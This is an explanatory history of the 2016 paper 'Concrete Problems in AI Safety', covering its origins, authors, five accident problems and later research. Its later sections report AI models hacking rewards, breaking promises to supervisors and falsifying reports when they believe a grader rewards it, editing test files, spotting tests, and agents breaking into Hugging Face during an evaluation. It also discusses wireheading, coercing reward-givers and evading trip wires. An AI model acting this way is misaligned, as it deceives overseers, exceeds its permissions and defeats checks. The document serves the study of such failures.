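# How "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" Was Written and Launched, 2015 to June 2016

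## Why was the paper written, and how did six authors come together?

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) is a research paper about accidents in machine learning. Six researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, posted it to the preprint server arXiv on 21 June 2016. They defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a machine-learning system, which excludes deliberate harm. They divided the subject into five problems: side effects (damage to things the designer never mentioned), reward hacking (getting a high score in a way that defeats its purpose), scalable oversight (ensuring good behaviour when checking it takes a lot of time or money), safe exploration (learning by trial and error without disastrous errors) and distributional shift (conditions that differ from those in training).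 Researchers had already written about all five. The new part was listing them together and presenting them to people who trained neural networks as problems they could run experiments on straight away.

Machine learning means building a program by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. Training adjusts the program to raise or lower a formal score, called the objective function. For a speech recogniser, the score might be the share of words transcribed correctly; for a program that plays Go, it might be the chance of winning. A system that chooses actions is called an agent, and its rule for choosing them is its policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and learns from numerical rewards. Training data are the examples a system learns from, and deployment data are the data it encounters in use. Most machine-learning systems are guaranteed to perform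 well only if training and deployment data follow the same distribution, a condition that Amodei and colleagues call hard to check and rare in practice.

### The quarrel of 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a bestseller about machines that outperform people at nearly everything. Bostrom was largely worried about giving such a machine the wrong objective. If its goal omits something people care about, the machine may pursue that goal at their expense and be too capable for them to stop. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter in which researchers called for work on gaining AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls. About 8,600 people signed it. Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark wrote the accompanying research priorities, which extended well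 beyond accidents to the regulation of autonomous weapons and the economic effects of automation.

Many working researchers thought all this was premature. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about long-term AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The remark comes up in Ariel Conn (2016), *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei for the Future of Life Institute. Conn had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer. She recalled that speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described research on control, transparency and bias, which are also long-term issues.

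Amodei and his co-authors drew on both camps. They agreed that a wrong objective was a real danger and cited Bostrom's book for it. But they also cited two of the book's critics, Ernest Davis and Neil Lawrence, and complained that talk of extreme scenarios "can lead to unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They thought people could discuss accidents usefully without invoking superintelligence.

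A third group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted theory first. This Berkeley nonprofit studied idealised problems, such as ones that assume unlimited computing power, hoping to work back to realistic cases later. The essay *MIRI's Approach* begins the institute's case with the claim that it is dangerous to create a powerful AI system without understanding why it works. On that view, experiments with the neural networks of 2015 could seem irrelevant.

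Amodei and Steinhardt, two of the future authors, had been arguing with MIRI for some time. In October 2013 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, brought them to a meeting with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser. Karnofsky opened by admitting that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained about MIRI's strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky argued that designers must build safety in from the ground up. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in the process engineers can add it. Amodei asked why an opaque but ordinary vision module should make a larger system dangerous.

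Then Yudkowsky raised what he called context change. If a system runs ten thousand times in simulation and then once in the real world, he said, the last run is not an independent draw from the same distribution. A statistical guarantee based on the simulations may therefore provide little assurance in the real world. Yudkowsky, whose programme Amodei and Steinhardt had come to question, was describing distributional shift, one of the paper's five problems. He and Steinhardt disagreed about the remedy. Steinhardt argued for statistical guarantees, while Yudkowsky doubted that testing could give anyone even 90 percent confidence in a superintelligent system.

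### Steinhardt's essay and Christiano's posts

Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions that informal posts about safety by two of its authors inspired parts of the paper. One was an essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, that Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford, put on his blog on 24 June 2015, almost a year before the paper. Steinhardt (2015) argued that AI systems, even those of the day, deserve the engineering care that a bridge gets. He tentatively concluded that in the long run they also deserve precautions beyond that.

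On the first question, Steinhardt listed several complaints about machine-learning models. They are opaque, with hundreds of thousands of parameters that nobody can interpret. They can't be divided into independent parts, so changing one piece may change the behaviour of everything else. They are also fragile. He cited work by Hal Daumé and Daniel Marcu in which a program for picking out names in text scored 92% on one dataset and 58% on another that looked much the same. Nobody has good rules for predicting when a model that works in one situation will work in another. He thought other machine-learning researchers would accept all of this, but said very few of them were doing anything about it.

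For the second question, Steinhardt set a higher bar, harm to a large fraction of the world's population, and considered cyber-attacks, autonomous weapons, mass unemployment, opaque systems and "mis-optimization", in which a capable system pursues too narrow a goal. He thought mis-optimization was possible because a system that has learned a false fact can notice its bad predictions, while one that has learned the wrong values may never encounter anything that corrects them. Capabilities should therefore be easier to improve than values, and he saw this gap more as a permanent feature of learning than as a defect of present techniques.

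Much of this reappears in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", rearranged. Fragility became distributional shift, and mis-optimization is close to what the paper describes as having the wrong objective function. The paper cites Steinhardt's essay where it says that almost every branch of engineering has accidents and that AI may need particular attention to them. It drops the test of global catastrophe, and mentions weapons, security, unemployment and transparency only in a list of neighbouring topics. Steinhardt had ended with five research directions, none of which is among the paper's five, although his "weakly supervised learning", in which a system must infer what people value from unreliable evidence, is closely related to scalable oversight.

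The other source was "AI Control", Christiano's series of about forty posts, which the Future of Life Institute funded with a grant. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* describes the series as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems. *Scalable AI control* defines AI control as the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, to the best of the systems' abilities. It calls an approach scalable if it keeps working as well, or better, as the systems improve.

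To illustrate the second definition, suppose the user of a reinforcement-learning system presses a button to reward it when it does a task well. This works well with a weak system. But if the system plans parties better than the user can, the user can no longer tell a good plan from one that merely looks good, so training favours plans that look good. Worse, the system could get the button pressed by deceiving or threatening the user. The method works today because systems are too weak to do these things, and progress will change that. Christiano had made a related point in *The steering problem*, using the example of asking an AI to organise a conference. Evaluating the result thoroughly takes a lot of resources, while a superficial evaluation leads to a conference optimised for superficial metrics.

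In *A possible stance for AI control research*, Christiano proposed that researchers look for scalable safety methods and try them out on today's systems, even though those systems are too weak to cause serious trouble. He conceded that AI might take decades and owe little to current techniques. But he thought any other guess about future systems was just as shaky, and if the problem was far off, a larger and better-informed community would be there to handle it. Work on existing systems also put safety researchers in touch with the people who would one day have to build their results into AI systems.

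Christiano reported one rebuttal, that somebody following this advice in an earlier era would have studied how to control expert systems, the hand-written rule programs that once dominated AI, and the work would be useless now. He thought even a one-in-ten chance that such programs would scale past human ability would have justified the effort, and that later researchers could make up for losing a ten-year head start on foundational questions without much difficulty. This is probably where he and MIRI differed most, since the case for doing theory first depends on some research being slow and impossible to hurry.

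The posts strongly resemble the paper. Amodei and his colleagues wanted problems that were "ready for experimentation today", and one of their five, "scalable oversight", uses a favourite adjective of Christiano's. Another of his essays, on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, is even closer to the paper. But the six authors say only that the posts inspired parts of it, and Amodei had his own reasons for preferring existing systems. Neither blogger was an alarmist. Steinhardt expected AI to be a net good, and Christiano guessed that doing nothing about control would probably turn out fine, but worked on it in case it did not.

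### How the authors have explained it

Amodei gave a full account to Seth Baum, the executive director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, in the interview that Conn introduced. It was published ten weeks after the paper. He began with speech recognition, which he had worked on at Baidu. A system trained on unaccented American speakers with no background noise did very well, but then did terribly on accents or noisy recordings. His impression that such systems could fail badly grew stronger at Google, after the company's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas. Over the following year he became interested in reinforcement learning. Engineers were starting to use it on physical things such as robots, cars and the power supply of Google's data centres, and most of the failures he had in mind were mundane.

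So he turned to the literature, which covered his worries only in pieces. Papers on one sort of failure had little connection with papers on another, many dealt with a single application, and much of the work predated the previous three or four years of progress in neural networks. He had also read Bostrom and Yudkowsky and found them thought-provoking, but he thought it important for researchers studying how learning systems go wrong to stick for now to the kinds of system that people had built. He saw a "middle space" between the scattered papers and the far-future speculation, and the paper was meant to fill it, half as a review and half as an agenda.

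A year later, Amodei explained the framing to Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*. He wanted to ask what can go wrong conceptually, regardless of how powerful the system is, because the same wrong objective can cause problems in a game-playing agent, a cleaning robot or a machine with general intelligence. He did not share the view, which he associated with MIRI, that catastrophe was the default outcome, but he thought the destruction of humanity was a possibility worth taking seriously. So the paper's everyday examples were a choice about method, and they don't show that its lead author dismissed the larger fear.

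A quite different account comes from a later filmed conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei, Olah and others went on to start. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the first speaker is plainly Amodei from context. He says he worked on the paper to procrastinate on another project, which he has since forgotten. He and Olah decided to write down some open problems in safety and ground them in the machine learning of the time, because people usually discussed the subject in an abstruse way. A second speaker, apparently Olah, calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many researchers did not take safety seriously, he says, and the aim was to collect problems that people would accept as reasonable, often because they were already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. He remembers spending a long time talking to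 20 researchers at Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group, to build support for publishing.

Another founder, who had come to AI from physics, offers an explanation for why a list of engineering problems needed a campaign. He found that the "AI winter", the long slump that followed earlier overpromising, had left AI researchers wary of anything that sounded ambitious. To worry about safety, you have to believe that AI could become very powerful, and in those years that was awkward to say among colleagues.

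The two accounts don't conflict on most points. Procrastination led Amodei to sit down and write on a particular day, and the brittle recognisers had given him something to write about. Both accounts include the wish to bring an abstract debate down to existing systems. Both also mention the scattered literature, but in the 2016 account it is a gap that a review could fill, while in the later one it is proof to a doubtful colleague that these problems were already respectable.

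The accounts of how the authors came together are harder to reconcile. Amodei told Baum that the co-authors "all found" they had the same general perspective, which suggests that like-minded people came together on their own. The second speaker at Anthropic describes recruiting co-authors partly for their institutions. Both descriptions could fit the same six people, and each speaker had reasons for his emphasis. In 2016 Amodei was presenting a new paper to a sceptical field and was unlikely to mention the lobbying behind it. The founders were talking years later, in a film about their own company. The best evidence from the time is in the acknowledgements, where "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks the Google Brain team for "encouraging us to publish this work". That fits a period of persuasion inside Google, although it can't confirm the figure of 20.

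### The six authors

The paper lists Amodei, Olah and Mané at Google Brain, Steinhardt at Stanford, Christiano at the University of California, Berkeley, and Schulman at OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory then about half a year old. It credits Amodei and Olah as equal contributors. Amodei had trained as a physicist and helped lead Baidu's Deep Speech 2 project before he joined Google. He left for OpenAI within weeks of the paper's release. Olah was known for visualising what neural networks learn and for blog posts explaining machine learning to a wide audience.

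Several of the six knew one another long before 2016. Olah, if he is the speaker, was 19 when he first met Amodei on a visit to the Bay Area, and the two later had adjacent desks at Google Brain. Amodei and Steinhardt were on Karnofsky's side in a 2013 discussion. Steinhardt, whom Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) lists as a graduate student and a science advisor to Open Philanthropy, thanked Christiano and Karnofsky for comments on his essay. It is less clear how Schulman and Mané became involved. Amodei names them in the 2016 interview but doesn't say what drew them to the project.

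Christiano was also a student. He finished his doctorate, in learning theory, in 2017, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). The Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which also paid for his blog, supported his work on the paper. He did a minority of that work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. So the institute behind the open letter helped fund one of the authors who wanted to move the discussion away from extreme scenarios.

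The authors thank nine people for detailed feedback, among them Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. They thank twenty more for discussions and comments. These can't be the twenty Brain researchers of the later story, because many worked elsewhere. They included Jeff Dean, who led Google Brain, but also Karnofsky and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. People from most sides of the public quarrel of 2015 had talked to the authors before the paper came out.

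Who wrote which part is mostly guesswork. The paper has no statement of contributions, and Amodei told Baum only that they "all worked together". The citations offer some hints, though citing a co-author's work is weak evidence of who wrote a passage. In the pages on distributional shift, the paper reports that one of its authors had found it useful to train speech recognisers on many kinds of data, citing Amodei's work at Baidu. The same pages draw on a method for estimating a model's error without labelled examples, which Steinhardt had developed with Percy Liang at Stanford. A footnote credits one of the paper's ideas for limiting side effects to Greg Wayne, who is not among the six.

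## What can go wrong when a system is given the wrong objective?

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design failed. In the first case, the designer writes down the wrong objective function, so the system does harm even if it learns perfectly from unlimited data. Side effects and reward hacking both start with this mistake. In the second, the designer knows the right objective, or could find it out by asking someone, but asking often is impractical. This is the problem of scalable oversight. In the third, the objective is right, but the system acts badly because it learned from too little or badly chosen data, or because its model is too simple. Safe exploration and distributional shift are problems of this kind.

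"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example throughout, and the robot can fail in all of these ways. It knocks over a vase because the straight path is faster. It throws out a stray phone along with the candy wrappers because checking every object with its owner would take too long. It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket. It carries habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Separating these failures is useful because they have different remedies. More training data might help the robot on the factory floor, but it wouldn't protect the vase, because even a robot that understood the office perfectly would have no reason to walk around it.

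The paper cites three trends as reasons to expect more trouble. First, researchers were turning to reinforcement learning, which ties a system closely to its environment. Second, agents and environments were becoming more complex, so more could break and there were more loopholes to find. The authors suspected that so few people had studied these problems because earlier systems were simple. Third, systems were gaining autonomy. A speech recogniser that makes a mistake puts a wrong word on a screen, but a program running an industrial process can do damage that nobody is in a position to correct. This was a judgement about where the field was heading, and the paper offered no accident figures to support it.

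### Side effects

Suppose the robot has to carry a box across a room and a vase stands in the way. As an illustration, the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes four steps and goes through the vase, for a score of 6. The route around it takes six steps, for a score of 4. Because the objective omits the vase, breaking it doesn't affect the score, so the robot breaks it to save two steps. A penalty for breaking the vase would change the robot's choice only if it exceeded 2 points.

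Anyone who thinks of the vase can add that penalty, but an office also has sockets to short out and walls to scrape, and nobody can list every possible harm. People don't need such a list to take care. In the interview that Conn introduced, Amodei pointed out that parents driving their children to school try not to run anyone over, although no one gave them that as a separate task.

Amodei and colleagues preferred a general solution to side effects over leaving each case to the system's designer, because knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job and a method that prevents it in one might carry over to others. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the way people have arranged a room partly reflects what they want.

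The obvious general solution is to penalize the robot for any change to its surroundings. In the crudest version, the penalty grows with d(s_i, s_0), the distance between the environment's present state, s_i, and its initial state, s_0. Suppose the penalty is 3 points for every object that is no longer as it was. The robot loses 3 points for moving the box on either route, and another 3 if it breaks the vase. The direct route now scores 0 and the detour 1, so the robot takes the detour and the vase survives. If the penalty were more than 4 points per object, even the detour would score below zero, and the robot would do best to leave the box where it was.

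Then a colleague takes a cup from the shelf and puts it on her desk. The robot loses 3 points because the cup has moved, even though the robot didn't move it. If it can put the cup back in two steps, it gains a point by doing so. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" rejects this crude version of the penalty because it makes an agent resist all change, including natural change and other people's actions.

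A better version of the penalty compares the future that follows from the agent's policy with the one that would follow if it did nothing. The cup is on the desk in both futures, so the robot receives no penalty for it. The vase is broken only in the future where the robot acts, so the robot is still penalized for that. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, because a robot that suddenly stops moving while it holds a heavy box may drop it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests starting instead from a policy that is known to be safe but inefficient and improving on it, which requires having such a policy first. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the environment and measures distance between states. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as unchanging or as constantly changing.

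Another approach is to keep the agent out of positions from which it could easily do harm. Few people would want a cleaning robot to carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it didn't plan to use the water there. One measure of this potential is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between the actions open to an agent and the states that may follow. Roughly, it measures in bits how much the agent could influence its surroundings through its choice of actions. An agent locked in a small room has little empowerment, but would have more if it had the key. Researchers often reward empowerment, which leads agents to pick up keys and avoid walls, but here the designer would penalise it.

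"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives a counterexample to its own idea of penalizing empowerment, which measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings, not how much damage it can do. An agent with a button that cuts the power to a million houses can only press it or not. That choice carries at most one bit, so the measure rates the agent as nearly powerless. Conversely, if someone in the room writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum, because each sequence of actions produces different notes. The penalty might even encourage the robot to smash the vase, since that removes the option of breaking it later.

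"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes its remaining proposals briefly. Designers could train agents on many tasks and let them learn a shared penalty for side effects, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid damaging the furniture. An agent could work with a person on that person's goals, an approach called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It could be rewarded for making its goal easy for an observer to infer, on the theory that actions with many side effects are harder to interpret. Or it could start uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are more likely to be bad than good. Working from people's interests has one clear advantage over penalising change, because the agent doesn't need to prevent side effects that everybody likes.

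"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed a first experiment in a toy world, where an agent has to move a block among vases that its reward never mentions. The vases would stand in new random places in every episode, so that the agent couldn't memorise a course. If a general penalty stopped the agent from knocking them over, researchers could move on to real environments and then to entirely new tasks.

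*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) followed this pattern, using small artificial environments with a visible reward and a hidden measure of performance. Two standard reinforcement-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden measure in environments where the two diverged. This was expected, because neither agent had a mechanism for dealing with the difference. The experiment confirms that ordinary training does not solve the problem, but it did not test the proposed penalties.

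### Reward hacking

In the vase example, the objective leaves something out. In reward hacking, the designer does try to measure what matters, but the agent finds an easier way to score well than doing what the designer intended. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes may close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans may make more messes. Such results had turned up before. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a timekeeping circuit instead produced a radio that picked up the regular signal of a nearby computer.

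Amodei and colleagues trace these failures to six causes, one of which is partial observation. The goal is a clean office, but the robot can see the office only through its camera, so its designers reward it for what the camera shows. In theory, they could always write an equivalent reward in terms of the robot's actions and observations, but that reward would often involve such complicated long-term dependencies that it would be unusable in practice.

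Complexity is another cause, because larger programs have more bugs and a more capable agent has more strategies that could exploit them. For example, it is possible in principle to run arbitrary code from inside Super Mario. Goals can also be too abstract for anyone to write down what counts as success. A neural network then has to learn it from examples, but carefully chosen inputs can fool neural networks, so an agent seeking reward may find an input that the network rates far too high.

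Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people use it as a target. In the paper's example, a robot that uses more cleaning supplies has ordinarily cleaned more of the office, or probably has, but if it is rewarded for using supplies, it may pour bleach down the drain. Feedback loops are a special case of the law. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, they get more clicks. An advertisement that is briefly popular by chance can then become permanently dominant, and clicks no longer indicate which advertisements are useful.

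"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the last cause, environmental embedding, as particularly hard to deal with. Textbooks treat reward as arriving from outside, but some sensor or set of transistors has to compute it, and that device is part of the world the agent acts on. An agent that plays a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score, which is called wireheading. If a person gives the reward, as with Christiano's button, tampering can mean coercing or harming that person.

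The authors argued that these mistakes have common causes that researchers can study, rather than being isolated errors by individual designers. They conceded that the damage was usually small in the simple systems of 2016. For example, an advertising company would notice a runaway feedback loop, lose some revenue and replace the program. The authors expected such problems to be harder to fix in agents that act over long periods, because an agent that has found an easy source of reward has no incentive to give it up.

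They listed ten defences, none of them complete. One of these, *adversarial reward functions*, addresses the problem that an ordinary reward function is fixed, so the agent can probe it throughout training. The reward function would become an agent too, and search for situations that the trained system rates highly but a person would rate low. For this to work, the checking agent has to be more powerful than the one it checks, in a sense that they call "somewhat subtle" and do not explain further.

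*Model lookahead* is meant to prevent wireheading. Once an agent has replaced its reward function, its designers can't punish it because they no longer control the reward. But if the agent plans ahead with a model of its environment, they can penalise it for planning the replacement. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares this to a person who doesn't want to start taking an addictive drug because they would probably enjoy it once hooked. The method works only on agents that plan in this way, and the penalty has to take effect before the replacement does. Someone must also be able to recognise a plan to tamper, which may be difficult if the plan is long.

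*Reward capping*, a much simpler method, sets an upper limit on the reward. This makes improbable strategies with enormous payoffs less attractive, such as exploiting a bug that writes a huge number into the score. A cap has no effect on the robot that closes its eyes, because that robot collects only the normal reward for a clean office. Designers may also have to cap the total reward, not just the reward at each step, or the agent can keep collecting the maximum indefinitely.

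*Trip wires* are weaknesses deliberately left in a system that an agent could exploit but shouldn't. The designers monitor them and stop the agent if it exploits one. This doesn't solve reward hacking, though it may reveal it in time to stop it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise and avoid the trip wires, then do something less obvious elsewhere.

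"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers the other six more briefly. Designers could hide from the agent how its reward arises, verify critical code and isolate the reward signal, harden learned rewards against misleading inputs, combine several rewards, train the reward function in advance and then freeze it, or make the agent indifferent to certain variables. The paper acknowledges gaps in most of these as well. For instance, a frozen reward function can't be updated to correct its errors, and a single bad behaviour may score well on several rewards at once.

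To study this experimentally, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls for more realistic versions of the "delusion box", a device from earlier theoretical work that lets an agent distort its own perceptions so that it appears to receive high reward. Researchers can attach such a box to any environment, but the paper suggests it would be more valuable to build worlds where the opportunity arises naturally, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent can bend the light around itself. An agent would pass if it still pursued the external goal.

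### A racing boat and a language model

Six months after the paper came out, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described an unplanned case of reward hacking. Jack Clark and Amodei reported on an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players are meant to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and had included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

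This is a nearly pure example of Goodhart's law. The researchers had expected a high score to go with a finished race, but under hard optimisation the boat scored highly without finishing. The example is persuasive because the game already existed and no one had designed it to fail. Still, it is only one game, and one of the paper's own lead authors reported it. It also says little about wireheading, since the boat earned its points within the rules and never tampered with the score counter. Capping the reward per step would probably not have helped, because the score came from a long series of ordinary hits.

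Clark and Amodei suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, or inferring a common-sense reward from many similar games. They had doubts about the last remedy because an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor in every game.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, uses the boat to separate two ideas that people often confuse. Reward hacking describes what a system does, while reward-seeking describes why it acts: it works out what would earn high reward and acts on the answer. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, because it had no notion of what a reward is. A language model might seek reward without hacking it, for example if it doesn't rig the tests that check its code because it expects a grader to notice. It would then lose its reason to behave well as soon as it thought nobody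 was checking.

Ordinary observation can't detect such a model, because serving the user and serving the grader look the same as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what models believe. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents swap the two standards. If the copies then behave differently, each favouring what its documents say the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader are driving the behaviour.

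The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a programming task only with a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor never to use it. A late version broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, had similar results. Even on trivial questions of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the late version tended more than the early one to choose what it believed the grader preferred.

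Reward hacking and reward-seeking turned out to be connected. Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the files that tested their work. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted in 2016 that reward hacking would become more common as agents grew more complex. The o3 result supports a related claim, that more reinforcement learning can make a model more attentive to its grader. The result comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the 87 percent figure does not describe the o3 that the public used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from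 before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find it. Nobody yet knows why the two models differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which may help explain the difference.

Meinke, a co-author of the o3 study, thinks that reward-seeking has already caused real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. He argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so the models must have generalised from pursuing high reward. This is one person's interpretation of a complicated incident. The evidence on trip wires is more direct but anecdotal. In transcripts that Højmark and colleagues selected as examples, some models recognised that a conflict between the user and the grader was a test. One of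 them, gpt-5.5, then wrote its code the way the user preferred.

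## What if good behaviour is costly to check, or the system is still learning?

Amodei and colleagues illustrate scalable oversight with a cleaning robot whose objective is how happy the user would be with its work after inspecting it for a few hours. Such an inspection would probably reveal a cracked vase or a mess under the rug, but training can take thousands of cleaning sessions, too many for anyone to inspect this way. Designers therefore rely on signals that are easier to check, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office or whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

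Relying on these signals aggravates side effects and reward hacking. A thorough inspection might penalise both, while the cheap signal misses them.

### Learning from a few inspections

The main proposal is semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent acts as usual, and its designers judge it on every step or episode (an episode is one complete attempt at the task), but it sees its reward on only a small fraction of them. According to a footnote, the discussion draws heavily on an informal essay that Christiano published in 2016.

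Suppose the robot cleans the office 1,000 times and the user inspects the result 100 times. The simplest approach is to run an ordinary learning algorithm on the 100 inspected sessions and ignore the other 900. Amodei and colleagues treat this as the baseline and expect the robot to learn very slowly this way. The challenge is to use the 900 uninspected sessions well enough that the robot learns almost as fast as if the user had inspected all 1,000.

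One way is to train a second model on the 100 inspected sessions to predict the reward, then use it to estimate ratings for the other 900. The robot learns from these estimates too, but gives them less weight because they may be wrong. It might discover that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection well, and that visible dirt is a rougher guide but is easy to check. It also has to learn when these signs stop predicting the rating. Even without estimated ratings, the robot can learn from the 900 sessions how its actions affect the office, which helps an agent that plans ahead.

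The authors were most interested in the version where the agent chooses which rewards to see. An agent learning Space Invaders, for example, might request its score only on frames where an enemy ship blows up, and work out most of the scoring from a few answers.

They also hoped that this arrangement would discourage concealment. If the robot hides a mess, the user's smile no longer predicts the result of the inspection, so the robot loses an easy source of information. This argument depends on the inspection being reliable, because if the user never finds hidden messes, the robot loses nothing by hiding them.

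In the proposed first test, which was deliberately easy, an agent would learn to balance a pole on a cart while seeing its reward in only a random 10 percent of episodes. Researchers would check whether it learned nearly as quickly as an agent that saw its reward in every episode. Atari games would come next, then perhaps robots that people rewarded directly.

Amodei and colleagues also thought hierarchical reinforcement learning was particularly promising. In this approach, a top-level agent makes a few broad decisions, such as to clean the kitchen, and delegates each one to a sub-agent, which it rewards for finishing. The sub-agent may delegate in turn, down to agents that control the motors. A person has to rate only the top-level agent, and only occasionally, because the agents below get frequent rewards from the level above.

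A footnote in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that sub-agents may do things that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as that agent may do things that don't serve the person's. For example, a top-level agent that rewards its kitchen cleaner for the absence of visible dirt has the user's original problem. The paper calls this "an intriguing analogy" and suggests that work on hierarchical reinforcement learning and work on AI safety might inform each other. The analogy also means that delegation alone could reproduce the oversight problem at every level.

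### What people can teach by comparing clips

A year later, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) went further than the 10 percent test by training agents that had no access to the true reward. The method was a version of the reward predictor, and Amodei was a co-author.

While the agent practised, a person watched pairs of video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better. A neural network then learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the network predicts for clips A and B, the model's probability that the person prefers A is

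e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

If A's predicted reward totals 2 and B's totals 1, for example, the predicted probability that the person chooses A is about 73 percent. If the person keeps choosing B, training lowers A's predicted reward relative to B's. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward, which produced new behaviour for the person to compare. The team asked for comparisons because people gave them more consistently than numerical scores.

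On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents learned a good deal on most of them, but they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. People could also teach behaviour for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. Overall, people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agents' interactions with their environments.

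Two results from Christiano and colleagues complicate the 2016 proposals. To find the most informative clips, they picked pairs on which several copies of the reward predictor disagreed, but on some tasks this did worse than picking at random. They also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies became very long. That result counts against one of the proposed defences against reward hacking, training the reward function in advance and then freezing it.

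The experiment is strong evidence that a learned reward can substitute for a true one when a person can judge progress from a second or two of video. People can judge a backflip that quickly, but not an office that takes hours to inspect.

### When the judge is weaker than the system

*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a close modern counterpart to the 10 percent test. The team trained a language model on mathematics problems, only some of which came with answers. Adding 3,000 problems without answers to 1,000 with answers, and rewarding the model for confidence on those without, raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The team did much better when it used a problem without an answer only if the model's progress on it resembled its progress on the problems with answers. Trained this way on 4,000 problems with answers and 12,000 without, the model beat one trained on 45,000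 problems with answers.

That shows how useful a few correct labels can be, but someone still has to supply them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied what happens when the only judge is a weaker AI model. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.) They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and had a smaller Gemini model decide whether each solution was right. They withheld the true answers from both models and used them to measure what happened.

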